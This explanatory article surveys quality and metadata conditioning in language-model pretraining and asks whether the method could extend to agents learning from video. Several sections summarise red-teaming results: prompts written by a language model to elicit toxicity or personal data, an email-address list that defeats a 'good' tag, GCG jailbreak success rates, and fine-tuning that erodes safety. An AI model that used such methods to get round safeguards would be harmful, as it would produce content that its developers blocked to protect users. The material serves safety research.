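# Quality and Metadata Conditioning: From Language-Model Pretraining to Agents Trained on Video

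## Mixed-quality data, behavior priors and conditioning labels

Quality and metadata conditioning is a method for training generative models on data of uneven quality. Developers label each piece of training data with, for example, a quality score or the web address it came from, and the model receives that label as extra input. A user can later choose a label, and the model produces output like the training data that carried it. Researchers have used the method with language models since at least 2017, and by 2021 others had applied it to robot control. A newer possibility is to apply it to agents that learn to act from video of many people with varying skill.

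### A mixture of authors

Developers *pretrain* a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. The text comes from experts, amateurs, cranks and people having a bad day. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, start from the trouble this causes: the training objective raises the probability of every document alike, so the finished model also reproduces the falsehoods, insults and buggy code. With enough data and capacity, its output follows the distribution of the text it learned from, and that distribution is a mixture over authors:

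p(x) = Σ_c p(c) · p(x | c)

Here x is a document, c is a type of author, p(c) is that type's share of the data, and p(x | c) is the probability that an author of type c writes x. If careful authors wrote a fifth of the text, about a fifth of the model's unprompted samples should read like theirs.

No rule determines how finely to divide authors into components. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorize, gives each author's writing style a separate component. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) starts with one component per source of training data, then combines them into two, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved.

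Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles from a made-up encyclopedia. Equal numbers of articles came from authors who believed a set of propositions A, authors who believed a different set B, and authors who believed everything in both, including the contradictions. The articles were unlabeled by author type. Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% could only have come from someone who believed both. A linear classifier identified the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A articles, the network produced A propositions 89% of the time.

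Plain next-token training can separate unlabeled authors. However, the toy data was constructed as a clean mixture, and Andreas concedes that real language models do not infer their authors so neatly.

Real models can be expected to make some such inference because it helps prediction. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the traits, values and habits of style that persist across one speaker's documents, and note that inferring the persona makes the speaker's text easier to predict. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use the same idea to explain chat assistants. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and a prompt conditions the model, in the sense of conditional probability, so that the most likely continuation is the one a helpful character would give. They are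 unsure how complete this account is.

A prompt shifts the weights of the mixture, and it can shift them toward the ill-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how distinguishable the two components are, that if this component has nonzero weight, some prompt will bring out its behavior.

### Conditioning, filtering and weighting

Steering a model by prompt requires finding wording that a good author would have produced. *Conditioning* replaces that search with an explicit input. During training, the model receives each document together with its value of c and learns p(x | c) for each value, rather than only the sum. To generate text, the user fixes c and samples from that component. The model receives the label as a *tag*, which is a special token or a short string such as "Quality: 5". Korbak and colleagues scored each sentence with an automatic classifier,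 put one of two tags before it based on the score, and began generation from the tag for good text. This cut undesirable output by up to an order of magnitude.

The main alternatives to conditioning labels leave the model's input unchanged and adjust how much each piece of data counts in training. *Filtering* drops low-scored data. In Korbak and colleagues' version, a document whose average score falls below a threshold contributes nothing to the training loss, and the developers train on the remaining documents more than once to make up the lost volume. *Weighting* keeps all the data but counts low-scored data less. Reward-weighted regression, for example, multiplies the log-probability of each passage by exp(R/β), where R is the passage's score and β sets how steeply the weight falls as the score drops. A variant subtracts an estimate of the usual score at that point, so the weight depends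 on the *advantage*, meaning how much better the passage is than expected. Robot and tutoring researchers also weight human demonstrations. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes methods that reweight whole demonstrations, or single actions within them, by how reliable they seem.

Filtering out bad documents also removes any useful information in them. A rude forum post, for example, may contain correct chemistry. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier evidence that filtering out all undesirable text severely reduces a model's capabilities, and they argue for keeping that text in the training set under a tag that users never request. Weighting discards less data than filtering, but the model still learns a single blended distribution, and users have no input for selecting one part of it.

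### What a label can record

Labels for text fall into three groups. A *quality score* grades a document on a scale, such as the score for educational quality used in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025). A *preference token* marks only whether a passage scored above or below a threshold on some measure of human preference, such as a classifier's estimate of how toxic a sentence is. *Source metadata* records where a document came from, by web address, site or author. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that domain names such as en.wikipedia.org give about the right level of detail.

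Quality scores and preference tokens are ranked from good to bad, so a user can see which to ask for, but they require a human or automatic judge and reflect its mistakes. Most web text already comes with a web address, but addresses aren't ranked, so the user must already know which sites are worth imitating. It is unclear whether the model learns a ranking by itself. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* offers two hypotheses for why addresses help: the model may learn to favor documents from useful sources, or it may only learn a better-organized representation of the corpus, without learning which groups are good.

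Conditioning on labels can give control over what a model produces and can also speed up learning, but a label could do one without the other. Korbak and colleagues wanted control. The work on web addresses mostly measured learning speed, and on that measure *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels helped.

### From text to recorded behavior

*Behavioral cloning* is the counterpart of next-token prediction for agents. The training data pair each situation s with the action a that a demonstrator took in it, and the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, learns to give that action a high probability. Practitioners usually hope that the demonstrators are experts. When they are not, the mixture formula applies with x as a course of action and c as a type of demonstrator, and a policy cloned from many people becomes a *behavior prior*, a model of what people do next in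 a given situation, learned before any training on a particular task.

Demonstrations by weaker operators are worth keeping, at least in one recent experiment. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) used behavior cloning to train policies for simulated robot tasks on demonstrations from people who controlled the robot remotely. The dataset sorts these operators into better and worse groups. On one task with a 25-second limit, about 62 demonstrations from the worse group were as useful as 40 from the better group, so filtering out the worse group would have discarded demonstrations each worth nearly two thirds of a better one.

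Video shows the results of actions but not the key presses or joint movements behind them, so an agent can't learn to produce those actions directly from the data, as a language model learns to produce the tokens in a document. Developers can infer the missing actions with an *inverse dynamics model*. They record a small set of sessions with the actions included and train the model to infer each action from the situations before and after it. They then run the model over a large body of unlabeled video and train an agent to imitate the inferred actions. The Minecraft agent VPT was trained this way, with recordings by paid contractors as the small set and online gameplay videos as the large one.

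Inferring a past action takes fewer labeled examples than choosing the next one. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) use mazes to explain why in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*. If the player moved one square to the right, the action was "right", regardless of the maze's layout or the goal's location. Choosing the move requires knowing both. The inferred action is also less random, because several moves may be equally good but the player made only one. On a standard benchmark of 16 video games, cloning from inferred actions beat plain cloning by a wide margin in nine games and brought modest or no gains in the other seven.

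Developers can also pair the inverse dynamics model with a video model that predicts the next frame: predict where things will go, then infer the action that would take them there. Morin and colleagues show that, with unlimited unlabeled video, both routes arrive at the same policy,

π(a | s) = ∫ h(a | s, s′) · v(s′ | s) ds′

where h is the inverse dynamics model, v is the video model and s′ is the next situation. The equation also suggests where a label for the demonstrator should go. An expert and a novice who press the jump key press the same key, so h can usually do without c. They differ in what they bring about next, which is the business of v, or of the policy that replaces the pair.

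*Latent actions* further reduce the need for labeled sessions. One model compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and a second model must rebuild the later frame from the earlier frame and the code alone. Because the code is short, it tends to keep whatever distinguishes one possible next frame from another, which is often what the person did. A policy learns to predict these codes from unlabeled video, and a small labeled set is then used to translate them into real key presses or motor commands.

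All of this assumes good demonstrators. Morin and colleagues treat the unlabeled video as a sample of expert behavior because, they argue, videos found in the wild tend to show experts or near-experts. That is doubtful for many activities, which is why a quality label would be useful.

### A worked example

Suppose a behavior prior learns from clips of one recurring situation in which people either choose action A or do something else. Experts made 20% of the clips and choose A 90% of the time. Novices made the other 80% and choose A 30% of the time. A model without tags gives A the probability

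0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

which is the habit of no one in the data. A model that trained with tags, and now has the expert tag as input, chooses A 90% of the time. Filtering gets to 90% as well, at the price of four clips in five. Weighting lands in between. If each expert clip counts four times, experts and novices contribute equally and the probability of A is 60%; it reaches 90% only when the novices' weight falls to zero, and by then weighting has become filtering.

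This works only if the tags are accurate. If the tagger mislabels one in ten clips from each group, the clips tagged "expert" include 18 by experts for every 8 by novices, and the tagged model chooses A about 72% of the time. Filtering by the same tags gives the same result.

If the untagged model can also see that the same person chose A once before in the same situation, the probability that the person is an expert rises from 20% to 0.18 / 0.42, or 43%, by Bayes' rule. The probability that the next choice is A rises from 42% to 56%. After three As in a row, the probability that the person is an expert is 87%. After a single choice other than A, it is about 3%. Recent history therefore provides some of the same information as the label, so a correct label adds less when the model can see more history.

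Chess is a real example because every player has a numerical rating (Elo) and the record contains every move. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model on the text of 16 million online games, without ratings. A linear classifier on the model's internal state could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen then added a "high skill" direction to the internal state. In ordinary games against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish, the model's win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. In games that opened with 20 random moves, it rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests this may be because the random moves look like poor play, and the model continues the game as poor players would. If so, a bad recent record can make a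 capable model play worse, and a skill tag would have to outweigh that record.

Other chess models receive the rating as a label. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) put both players' ratings in front of the moves, each encoded as a blend of a "weak" token and a "strong" one. Maia-2 takes the rating in eleven bands and learns to reproduce the moves of players in each band, including their blunders. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined positions where Maia-2 blunders under a low rating but finds the best move under a high one. They tested whether its internal state still encoded 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, and found the concepts about equally readable at every rating. Retraining only the last layer raised best-move accuracy under the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The label seems to mostly change how the model uses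 the concepts it encodes. That favors conditioning, because one network can learn from players of every level and still play like the best of them. But the study used only positions where Maia-2 could already find the best move, and few activities on video come with a label as reliable as a chess rating.

### Skill and conduct

A chess rating measures *skill*, how well a person achieves the aim, but not *conduct*, whether the way they achieve it is acceptable to others. The difference rarely shows in online chess because the rules forbid the worst conduct. It is clearer in driving, where someone can cross a city quickly and skillfully by forcing cyclists off the road. If action A in the example above is such a maneuver, the expert tag raises its frequency from 42% to 90%.

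Text labels have covered both skill and conduct. An educational quality score is closer to a skill label. Korbak and colleagues' toxicity score is a conduct label, as is the scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) that Minder and colleagues used to sort their pretraining documents. Skill may not be a single quantity. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) describes each person's behavior as a blend of several novice and several expert patterns, because one novice is overcautious while another is erratic or badly timed, and a single number would not distinguish them.

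It is an open question whether the approach that worked for modeling writers also works for modeling demonstrators in video. The same mixture formula applies, and chess shows that it can describe actions as well as words. But labels may be harder to get, since someone has to judge the skill and conduct of the person in each clip, often without knowing what that person was trying to do. It is also unclear how long a tag keeps its effect once the model is predicting from a history of its own actions and their consequences.

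## Experiments with preference tokens in text pretraining

In the founding experiment on preference tokens in pretraining, Korbak and colleagues trained small language models of 124 million parameters from scratch, each on 3.32 billion tokens of text. They compared standard training with five methods that use feedback on the text, and repeated the comparison for three kinds of undesirable output: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses and social security numbers, and Python code that breaks PEP 8, the language's style guide. They trained the toxicity and personal-information models on 1.95 million documents of general text, and the code models on 1.5 million Python files.

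### From a score to a token

Each sentence, or each line in the case of code, got a "good" or "bad" token based on an automatic score. For toxicity, the score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the sentence was toxic, and the sentence was "good" only if that probability was no higher than 0.00056. For personal information and code style, the score was the number of items of personal information or style violations per character. The threshold for both was zero, so a single email address or style violation was enough for "bad".

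The model then trained as usual, predicting each next token, including the "good" and "bad" tokens themselves. It therefore learned what text follows each of them and which of them to expect after the text so far. Korbak and colleagues left the tokens off 1% of sentences, a light form of *tag dropout*, which means omitting the tag from some training examples so that the model also works without it. This slightly improved the model's general ability with almost no increase in toxicity.

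To generate text, the researchers gave the model the marker that opens a new document, followed by a "good" token. For toxicity and personal information, they set the probability of both preference tokens to zero, so a single "good" token had to steer a sample of up to 128 tokens. For code, they blocked only the "bad" token, so the model could put a new "good" token before each line. They deleted these tokens afterwards.

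### Results against the alternatives

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored their toxicity. The average was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditioning, about thirteen times lower. The score was still falling when training ended, which suggests that more data would have lowered it further. The classifier that labeled the training text also scored the samples, so the result shows that the model learned what this classifier counts as toxic, including its errors.

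The rival methods were filtering, the two kinds of weighting described earlier, and *unlikelihood training*, which trains normally on good passages but lowers the probability of the tokens in bad ones. To check how much each method reduced the models' general ability, the researchers fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on eight standard language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark.

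| Method | What happens to low-scored text | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nothing | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditioning | "Bad" token in front | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Whole document dropped | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Its tokens made less likely | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Counts less | 58.2 | 70.1 |
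| Advantage-weighted regression | Counts less, relative to an expected score | 66.0 | 72.7 |

Gaps of less than a point are within the noise. The table does show a large drop for the toxicity models trained with weighting, and both weighting methods improved only slightly on standard training's preference scores. Korbak and colleagues also measured how far each model's output distribution was from that of GPT-3, a far more capable model. Conditioning was the only method that no other method beat on both this measure and the preference score in any of the three tasks.

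Filtering was the strongest alternative to conditioning. It did better than conditioning at Python style and ranked first or second on preference scores in every task, though it diverged most from GPT-3 on personal information and code. Filtering dropped whole documents, while conditioning labeled single sentences or lines, so some of conditioning's advantage may come from its finer labels.

Conditioning did worse when the models had to write working code. On HumanEval, a benchmark that runs generated programs against tests, most of the feedback methods fell well behind standard training. Only filtering caught up, and only when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Filtering and both weighting methods matched or beat conditioning there. Conditioning also made the samples less varied, as measured by the entropy of the words across them, although individual samples were not noticeably more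 repetitive. Some loss of variety is expected, because conditioning is meant to sample from only part of the distribution.

### Adversarial prompts

Samples without a prompt are an easy test, so Korbak and colleagues also used another language model, InstructGPT, to look for prompts that would draw out bad behavior. They started with a pool of prompts and scored each one by how bad the target model's 512 replies to it were on average. They then picked four prompts, favoring the most effective, showed them to InstructGPT as examples, and added the 20 new prompts it wrote to the pool. They did this for ten rounds and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

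After ten rounds of attacks, the conditioned models still scored up to an order of magnitude better than the standard ones on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. With every method, scores worsened from round to round and showed no clear plateau by the tenth, so further rounds would presumably have worsened them more.

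The averages also don't show how the models did on the worst prompts. On toxicity, the strongest prompt against the standard model scored 0.96, while the strongest against the conditioned model scored only 0.16. The conditioned model did worse on personal information, scoring 0.058 compared with 0.036 for the standard model. It also scored higher on code, at 0.71 compared with 0.41, but the code score included violations in the prompt itself, so it is weak evidence about the replies.

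The most effective prompt for drawing personal information from the conditioned model was a list of five invented email addresses. After five addresses, a sixth is the likely continuation, whichever token came before them. In training, sentences with a detected address always carried the "bad" token. The "good" token may therefore be useless before such a list, because the model had almost never seen the two together. When a label and the text after it conflict, the training data doesn't determine which one the model should follow.

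### Conditioning from the start or at the end

Developers usually pretrain on everything and correct the model's behavior later. Korbak and colleagues compared this approach with conditioning from the start, using the same total amount of text. For the late starts, they took standard models partway through training and switched to a feedback method for either the last 1.6 billion tokens or the last 330 million. On personal information, where a lower score is better, conditioning from the start ended at 0.0013, while the late starts ended at 0.0018 with 1.6 billion tokens and 0.0023 with 330 million. The late scores are 1.4 and 1.8 times the early one, somewhat less than the two to three times the researchers claim, but late starts did worse on all three tasks. The gap was larger under attack: on personal information, it took ten rounds of adversarial prompting to bring the model conditioned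 from the start to the score that the fine-tuned model reached after one.

The late start was a handicap because the model had to learn two tokens that were new to its vocabulary. Both its preference scores and its general ability got worse for about the first 100 million tokens of late training, almost a third of the smaller budget. Korbak and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual correction method at the time, because their own runs with it could not compete with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore compares early feedback with a late version of much the same feedback, rather than with the best post-training available. On the other hand, the late budgets were large, at 50% and 10% of training, compared with 0.2% to 1.6% in the instruction-tuning work they cite.

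In principle, it isn't obvious why the order should matter. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. In Bayesian inference, the order in which evidence arrives doesn't change the result. Korbak and colleagues' practical explanation is that language models, especially large ones, resist forgetting what they have learned, so a late correction has to overcome all the earlier training.

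### Why keep the bad text

Removing bad text from the pretraining data is one way to avoid teaching a model habits that may be hard to unlearn, but it also removes useful information. In addition, a model that has seen very little toxic text may represent toxicity poorly, which makes toxic behavior harder to suppress.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea. A network has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's *entanglement* as its largest overlap with any other concept,

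E_i = max_{j≠i} |v_i · v_j|

where v_i is the unit vector for concept i. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and their entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is rare in a cleaned corpus, pushing a model away from toxicity will also push it away from harmless things that share the direction.

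They then trained models with one billion parameters, without labels, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus a varying amount of text from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. With 10% 4chan text, the model's toxicity on a benchmark of prompts about demographic groups rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, as one would expect from imitation. The researchers then steered the models during generation by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads along directions associated with toxicity. Weak steering lowered the 4chan model's toxicity to 16.3 but the clean model's only to 36.3, and the two predicted ordinary web text about equally well. With more than 10% 4chan text, the benefit shrank.

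The advantage is less clear with stronger steering, which damages the models. At a similar level of damage, the 4chan model scored 8.2 on the demographic benchmark and the clean model scored 19.8, but on a second benchmark of prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, they scored 14.3 and 13.3. Fine-tuning also gave mixed results. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, the 4chan model scored 27.5 and the clean model 38.9. After supervised fine-tuning, they scored 37.6 and 39.3. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that uses a model's weights to search for text that makes it comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%.

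Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two labeling methods that Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed in 2023. One puts a numerical toxicity score in front of each sentence, and the other puts a plain statement such as "this is a non-toxic post". On the demographic benchmark these models scored 22.0 and 19.0, far better than the unlabeled clean model's 41.4. On the second benchmark they scored 28.3 and 30.1, barely better than the clean model's 31.2. Adding 4chan text and applying weak steering worked better than both labeling methods on both benchmarks. The two approaches could naturally be combined by labeling the 4chan posts.

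### Harmfulness tags

Korbak and colleagues mention an early use in a large model, Google's PaLM 2 (2023), which had toxicity control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data, with good results. The most detailed later test is *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which used models of 1.7 billion parameters and a corpus of 600 billion tokens. The researchers rated text for harm from 0 to 5. A language model then rewrote the milder harmful passages as educational text that explains the risks. It turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then reworked those dialogues into moral lessons.

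They also marked harmful passages by inserting copies of a tag at random positions, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%. Korbak and colleagues had instead put a single tag in front of each passage, and they had tagged good text as well. During generation, no one sets the tag. Instead, a decoding method called Safe Beam Search keeps several candidate continuations, checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next after each one, and discards the half most likely to produce it.

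This is the reverse of starting from a "good" token. Korbak and colleagues sample from p(x | good), while Maini and colleagues let the model write x and then use p(harmful | x) to reject it. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | good) ∝ p(good | x) · p(x)

Both depend on the association between label and text that the model learned in pretraining. Maini and colleagues use this association as a detector, which requires generating candidates that they throw away.

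Their main measure was the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. After instruction tuning with safety examples, the rates were low for all the models. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on grade-school math problems, which are unrelated to safety but known to erode it. After this, the model with standard pretraining complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model with the full recipe complied with 8.4%. A model pretrained only on text with a harm rating of 0 complied with 43.8%, more than the standard model, which had seen all the text. This fits Li and colleagues' argument for keeping bad text. Adding the rewritten passages to the safe text gave 33.6%, adding refusals gave 25.1%, and adding moral lessons gave 20.0%.

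The tag and the decoding method seem to account for the rest of the improvement, from 20.0% to about 8%. Maini and colleagues compare that 8% with about 30% for a model trained on the tag only during instruction tuning, and they conclude that late tagging is brittle. However, the two models also differ in pretraining. The 8% matches the figure for the full recipe, which includes the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, while the 30% model had standard pretraining. Measured from its own starting point, which is a fairer comparison, early tagging cut the rate by about 60%, from 20.0% to 8%, and late tagging cut it by a little over 20%, from 38.8% to 30%. Early tagging still looks better, but by less than the gap between 8% and 30% suggests. The early-tagged model was also trained on tagged examples again during instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that the tag would still work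 after post-training without them.

### When to introduce the tag

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, varied when harmful material entered training. It used the same kinds of data and the same size of model. Three models began training on the harmful material, in its rewritten and tagged forms, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, with only safe text before that point. A fourth model trained only on safe text.

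The best time to introduce the tag depended on whether generation used it. With Safe Beam Search, models that had the tag from the beginning were the safest after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after the math fine-tuning. Their internal activity also separated safe text from harmful text most cleanly. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag, introducing it 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining usually gave the safest models, and 20% was best after the math fine-tuning. Training on safe text alone gave the least safe models before instruction tuning. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks differed little among the four models, ranging from 35.6% to 37.2%, and was highest for the earliest start.

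The model that had the tag from the beginning learned it best, but under Safe Beam Search it was significantly less resistant to GCG attacks than the models that started at 20% or 60% of pretraining. Sam and colleagues don't have a confirmed explanation for why timing matters. They note that an earlier start also means more synthetic data, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, though safety did not rise steadily with the amount of that data.

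### Sentence labels and document labels

Earlier work on control tokens usually put one token in front of a whole document. Korbak and colleagues found that a token in front of each sentence or line worked substantially better. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give an argument that helps to explain this. Suppose Y is the next passage, C the text before it and F the label. A model that sees only the earlier text can't push its average prediction loss below the entropy H(Y | C), and with the label the floor drops to H(Y | C, F). The difference,

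I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

is the information the label adds to what the text has already given away, and it is all that training can gain from using the label. A document label adds a lot in the first few lines. A thousand words into a rude post, the rudeness is obvious and the label adds next to nothing, so the model has little reason to keep using it. A sentence label adds something each time the text changes, for example when an otherwise polite comment ends with an insult.

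Document labels can still work. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade documents on qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put one of five labels, from low to high, in front of each document. They aimed to improve ability and did not measure harm. They tested their models on benchmark questions, where a document label should work best because the answer comes soon after it. It is less clear whether the label's effect would last through a long piece of text.

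### Larger models and post-training

Cui and colleagues also provide the best evidence on whether labels help larger models. They trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on a mixture of about 106 billion tokens and labeled only the mathematics and code in it. Its average score over a set of benchmarks was 48.7, against 43.1 for the same training without labels, and its score on grade-school math problems was 50.2, against 35.8. They then took a model with 12 billion parameters that had already seen 12 or 18 trillion tokens and continued its training on labeled mathematics and code. The labels still helped, by up to 10.3 points on HumanEval after 18 trillion tokens. Labeling can therefore help larger models that have already seen a lot of text, at least where the label measures quality.

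The gain appeared only when the models received the label while answering. Without it, a model trained on labeled mathematics and code did about as well as one trained without labels. The baseline models could also receive the labels as prompts, so the gain didn't come from the wording alone.

Labels helped less in supervised fine-tuning, where the average gains on three datasets were 1.2, 0.8 and 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the data, which others had already selected carefully, leaving few differences in quality to label. Labels for conduct may also help less in post-training, because labels are most useful when the data are mixed, and developers have removed much of the mixture by then.

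### Keeping the label out of the prompt's reach

All these tags are in the same token stream as the rest of the text, and Castillo and colleagues think this is why prompts can override them. Without a label, the preceding text sets the weights of the mixture over authors, so a few sentences in the style of a Reddit thread can make the model write like a Reddit user. Setting the label directly takes that control away from whoever writes the prompt. But if the label is only one more token at the front, a long enough prompt can still override it, as the list of email addresses seems to have done.

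To solve this, Castillo and colleagues gave the labels a separate input, training a 3-billion-parameter model with an encoder that reads only the labels and a decoder that writes the text. The decoder can read the encoder's output at every step, but the text cannot change that output. For each segment of about 256 tokens, the encoder gets a list of features that the segment has and some that it lacks, from a vocabulary of 844, which is much more detailed than a label of "good" or "bad". They found these features by analyzing the internal activity of an existing model, so they did not have to decide in advance which qualities would matter. They also spliced the training text so that earlier passages predicted later ones less well, which raises I(Y; F | C) and makes the model rely more on the labels.

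Castillo and colleagues report that the separate input steered their model more strongly than prompts or changes to internal activity steered comparable open models. Their model also withstood optimized adversarial prompts that defeated those methods. Because the open models differ from theirs in data and training, the cleaner test is their comparison of a 400-million-parameter version with an ordinary decoder of the same size and training recipe. The version with the separate input could again be steered more strongly and was more robust.

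A prompt can still influence every feature that the user leaves unset, because the model predicts the missing labels from the text it has just written and then conditions on its own predictions.

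## Experiments with source metadata and quality scores in text pretraining

Source labels, unlike preference tokens, don't need an automatic judge. Keskar, McCann and colleagues introduced them to language modeling in *CTRL* (2019), with a model of 1.63 billion parameters trained on 140 GB of text. They began each stretch of text with a *control code* that named its source, such as "Wikipedia", "Books", "Reviews" or a particular Reddit forum. For general web pages, they used the full web address as the code.

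The same opening words led to different texts under different codes. After "A knife", the code for a horror forum produced a stabbing scene, and the code for product reviews produced a satisfied customer's review. Users could also invent web addresses. Given a made-up CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush, Obama or Trump depending on whether the address contained 2007, 2014 or 2018.

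Keskar and colleagues showed examples of this control but did not measure it. They also used Bayes' rule to rank sources by how likely each was to have produced a given sentence. For "Global warming is a lie.", the top three sources were forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. The researchers warn that this ranking doesn't measure truth, because people argue for and against a claim in the same places. The model learns how likely a sentence is to appear in each source, and it has no separate record of which sources are right.

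### Web addresses and a cooldown

CTRL always needs a control code. Later researchers wanted a model that benefits from labels in training and works without them afterwards. To measure *faster learning*, researchers test the model without a label and compare it with an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. To measure *steering*, which choosing an author requires, they set the label and check whether the output changes as intended.

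*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* tested both source metadata and quality scores. In its method, *metadata conditioning then cooldown* (MeCo), a line with the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, precedes each document for the first 90% of training. The training loss counts only the document's own tokens, so the model learns to use the domain name but not to predict it. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on documents without this line.

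The cooldown matters because a model that has only seen labeled text does badly without labels. On ten standard question-answering tasks, it averaged 50.3 without an address, compared with 55.7 for a model trained the ordinary way. On commonsense questions its score fell from 64.8 to 37.2. Cooldowns of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and 30% was slightly worse.

With the cooldown, a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, hence the claim of 33% less data. A model trained on filtered data, the 70% of a larger pool of text that a classifier rated best, scored 56.0. This comparison is a little unfair to filtering, because the same classifier had already filtered the corpus.

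The gains held across three web corpora, at 1.1 points on C4, 0.8 on RefinedWeb and 1.0 on DCLM, the most heavily filtered of the three. Across model sizes, they were 0.2 points at 600 million parameters, 1.0 at 1.6 billion, and 0.6 at both 3 billion and 8 billion, although the largest model was trained on only 80 billion tokens. Each figure comes from a single run. To estimate the noise, the researchers repeated the last 10% of ordinary training on three different sets of text and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in the average. This estimate omits variation from the first 90%, so the gain at 600 million parameters could easily be noise, but the consistent gain of about a point elsewhere probably isn't.

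"A third less data" and "one point" describe the same result. At this stage of training, an ordinary model needs another 80 billion tokens to improve by one point, so a method that adds one point saves that much data. The gain was uneven across tests. The score rose by 5.2 on a set of elementary science questions and fell by 1.6 on questions about social situations.

One variant replaced each address with a random string, always the same string for the same site. The average score was again 56.7, so it was enough to identify which documents came from the same site, even without a meaningful address. Short topic descriptions written by another language model worked about as well, at 56.6, but generating them took about as much computing time as training the model.

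### Which labels speed up learning

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* compared web addresses with other labels by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web text. The researchers used tag dropout instead of a cooldown, leaving the label empty for a random 10% of the corpus throughout training. Full web addresses sped up learning, but a whole-number quality score, a label for topic and format, and several combinations of labels did not.

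*Beyond URLs*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, used the same model and data but added finer-grained versions of the labels. It revises the earlier conclusion that only URLs help. The table shows its results, averaged over nine tasks with no label supplied at test time. The last column shows how many tokens each model needed to match ordinary training on 100 billion tokens.

| Label in front of the text | Possible values | Average score | Tokens needed |
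|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 | 100 billion |
| Full web address | One per page | 47.7 | 60 billion |
| Quality score, rounded to a whole number | 3 | 46.6 | No saving |
| Quality score, to one decimal place | 26 | 47.3 | 60 billion |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 576 | 46.7 | No saving |
| Topic and format in free wording | Unlimited | 47.3 | 80 billion |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 1 | 47.1 | Some saving |

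The quality-score results fit the conclusion that only fine-grained labels help. FineWeb-Edu keeps only documents that score at least 3 out of 5 after rounding, so the rounded label had just three values and most of the bad text was already gone. However, the number of values can't fully explain the results, because 576 topic and format combinations had no effect while 26 quality levels helped.

The last row is harder to explain, because five tokens that are identical for every document carry no information about any of them, yet they recovered part of the gain. The researchers found that the model attended to these tokens differently depending on the quality of the text that followed, and they suggest that the model used the tokens to store its own sorting of documents. If so, some of the benefit comes from giving the model a place to keep such information, and a developer could get that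 part without labeling any documents.

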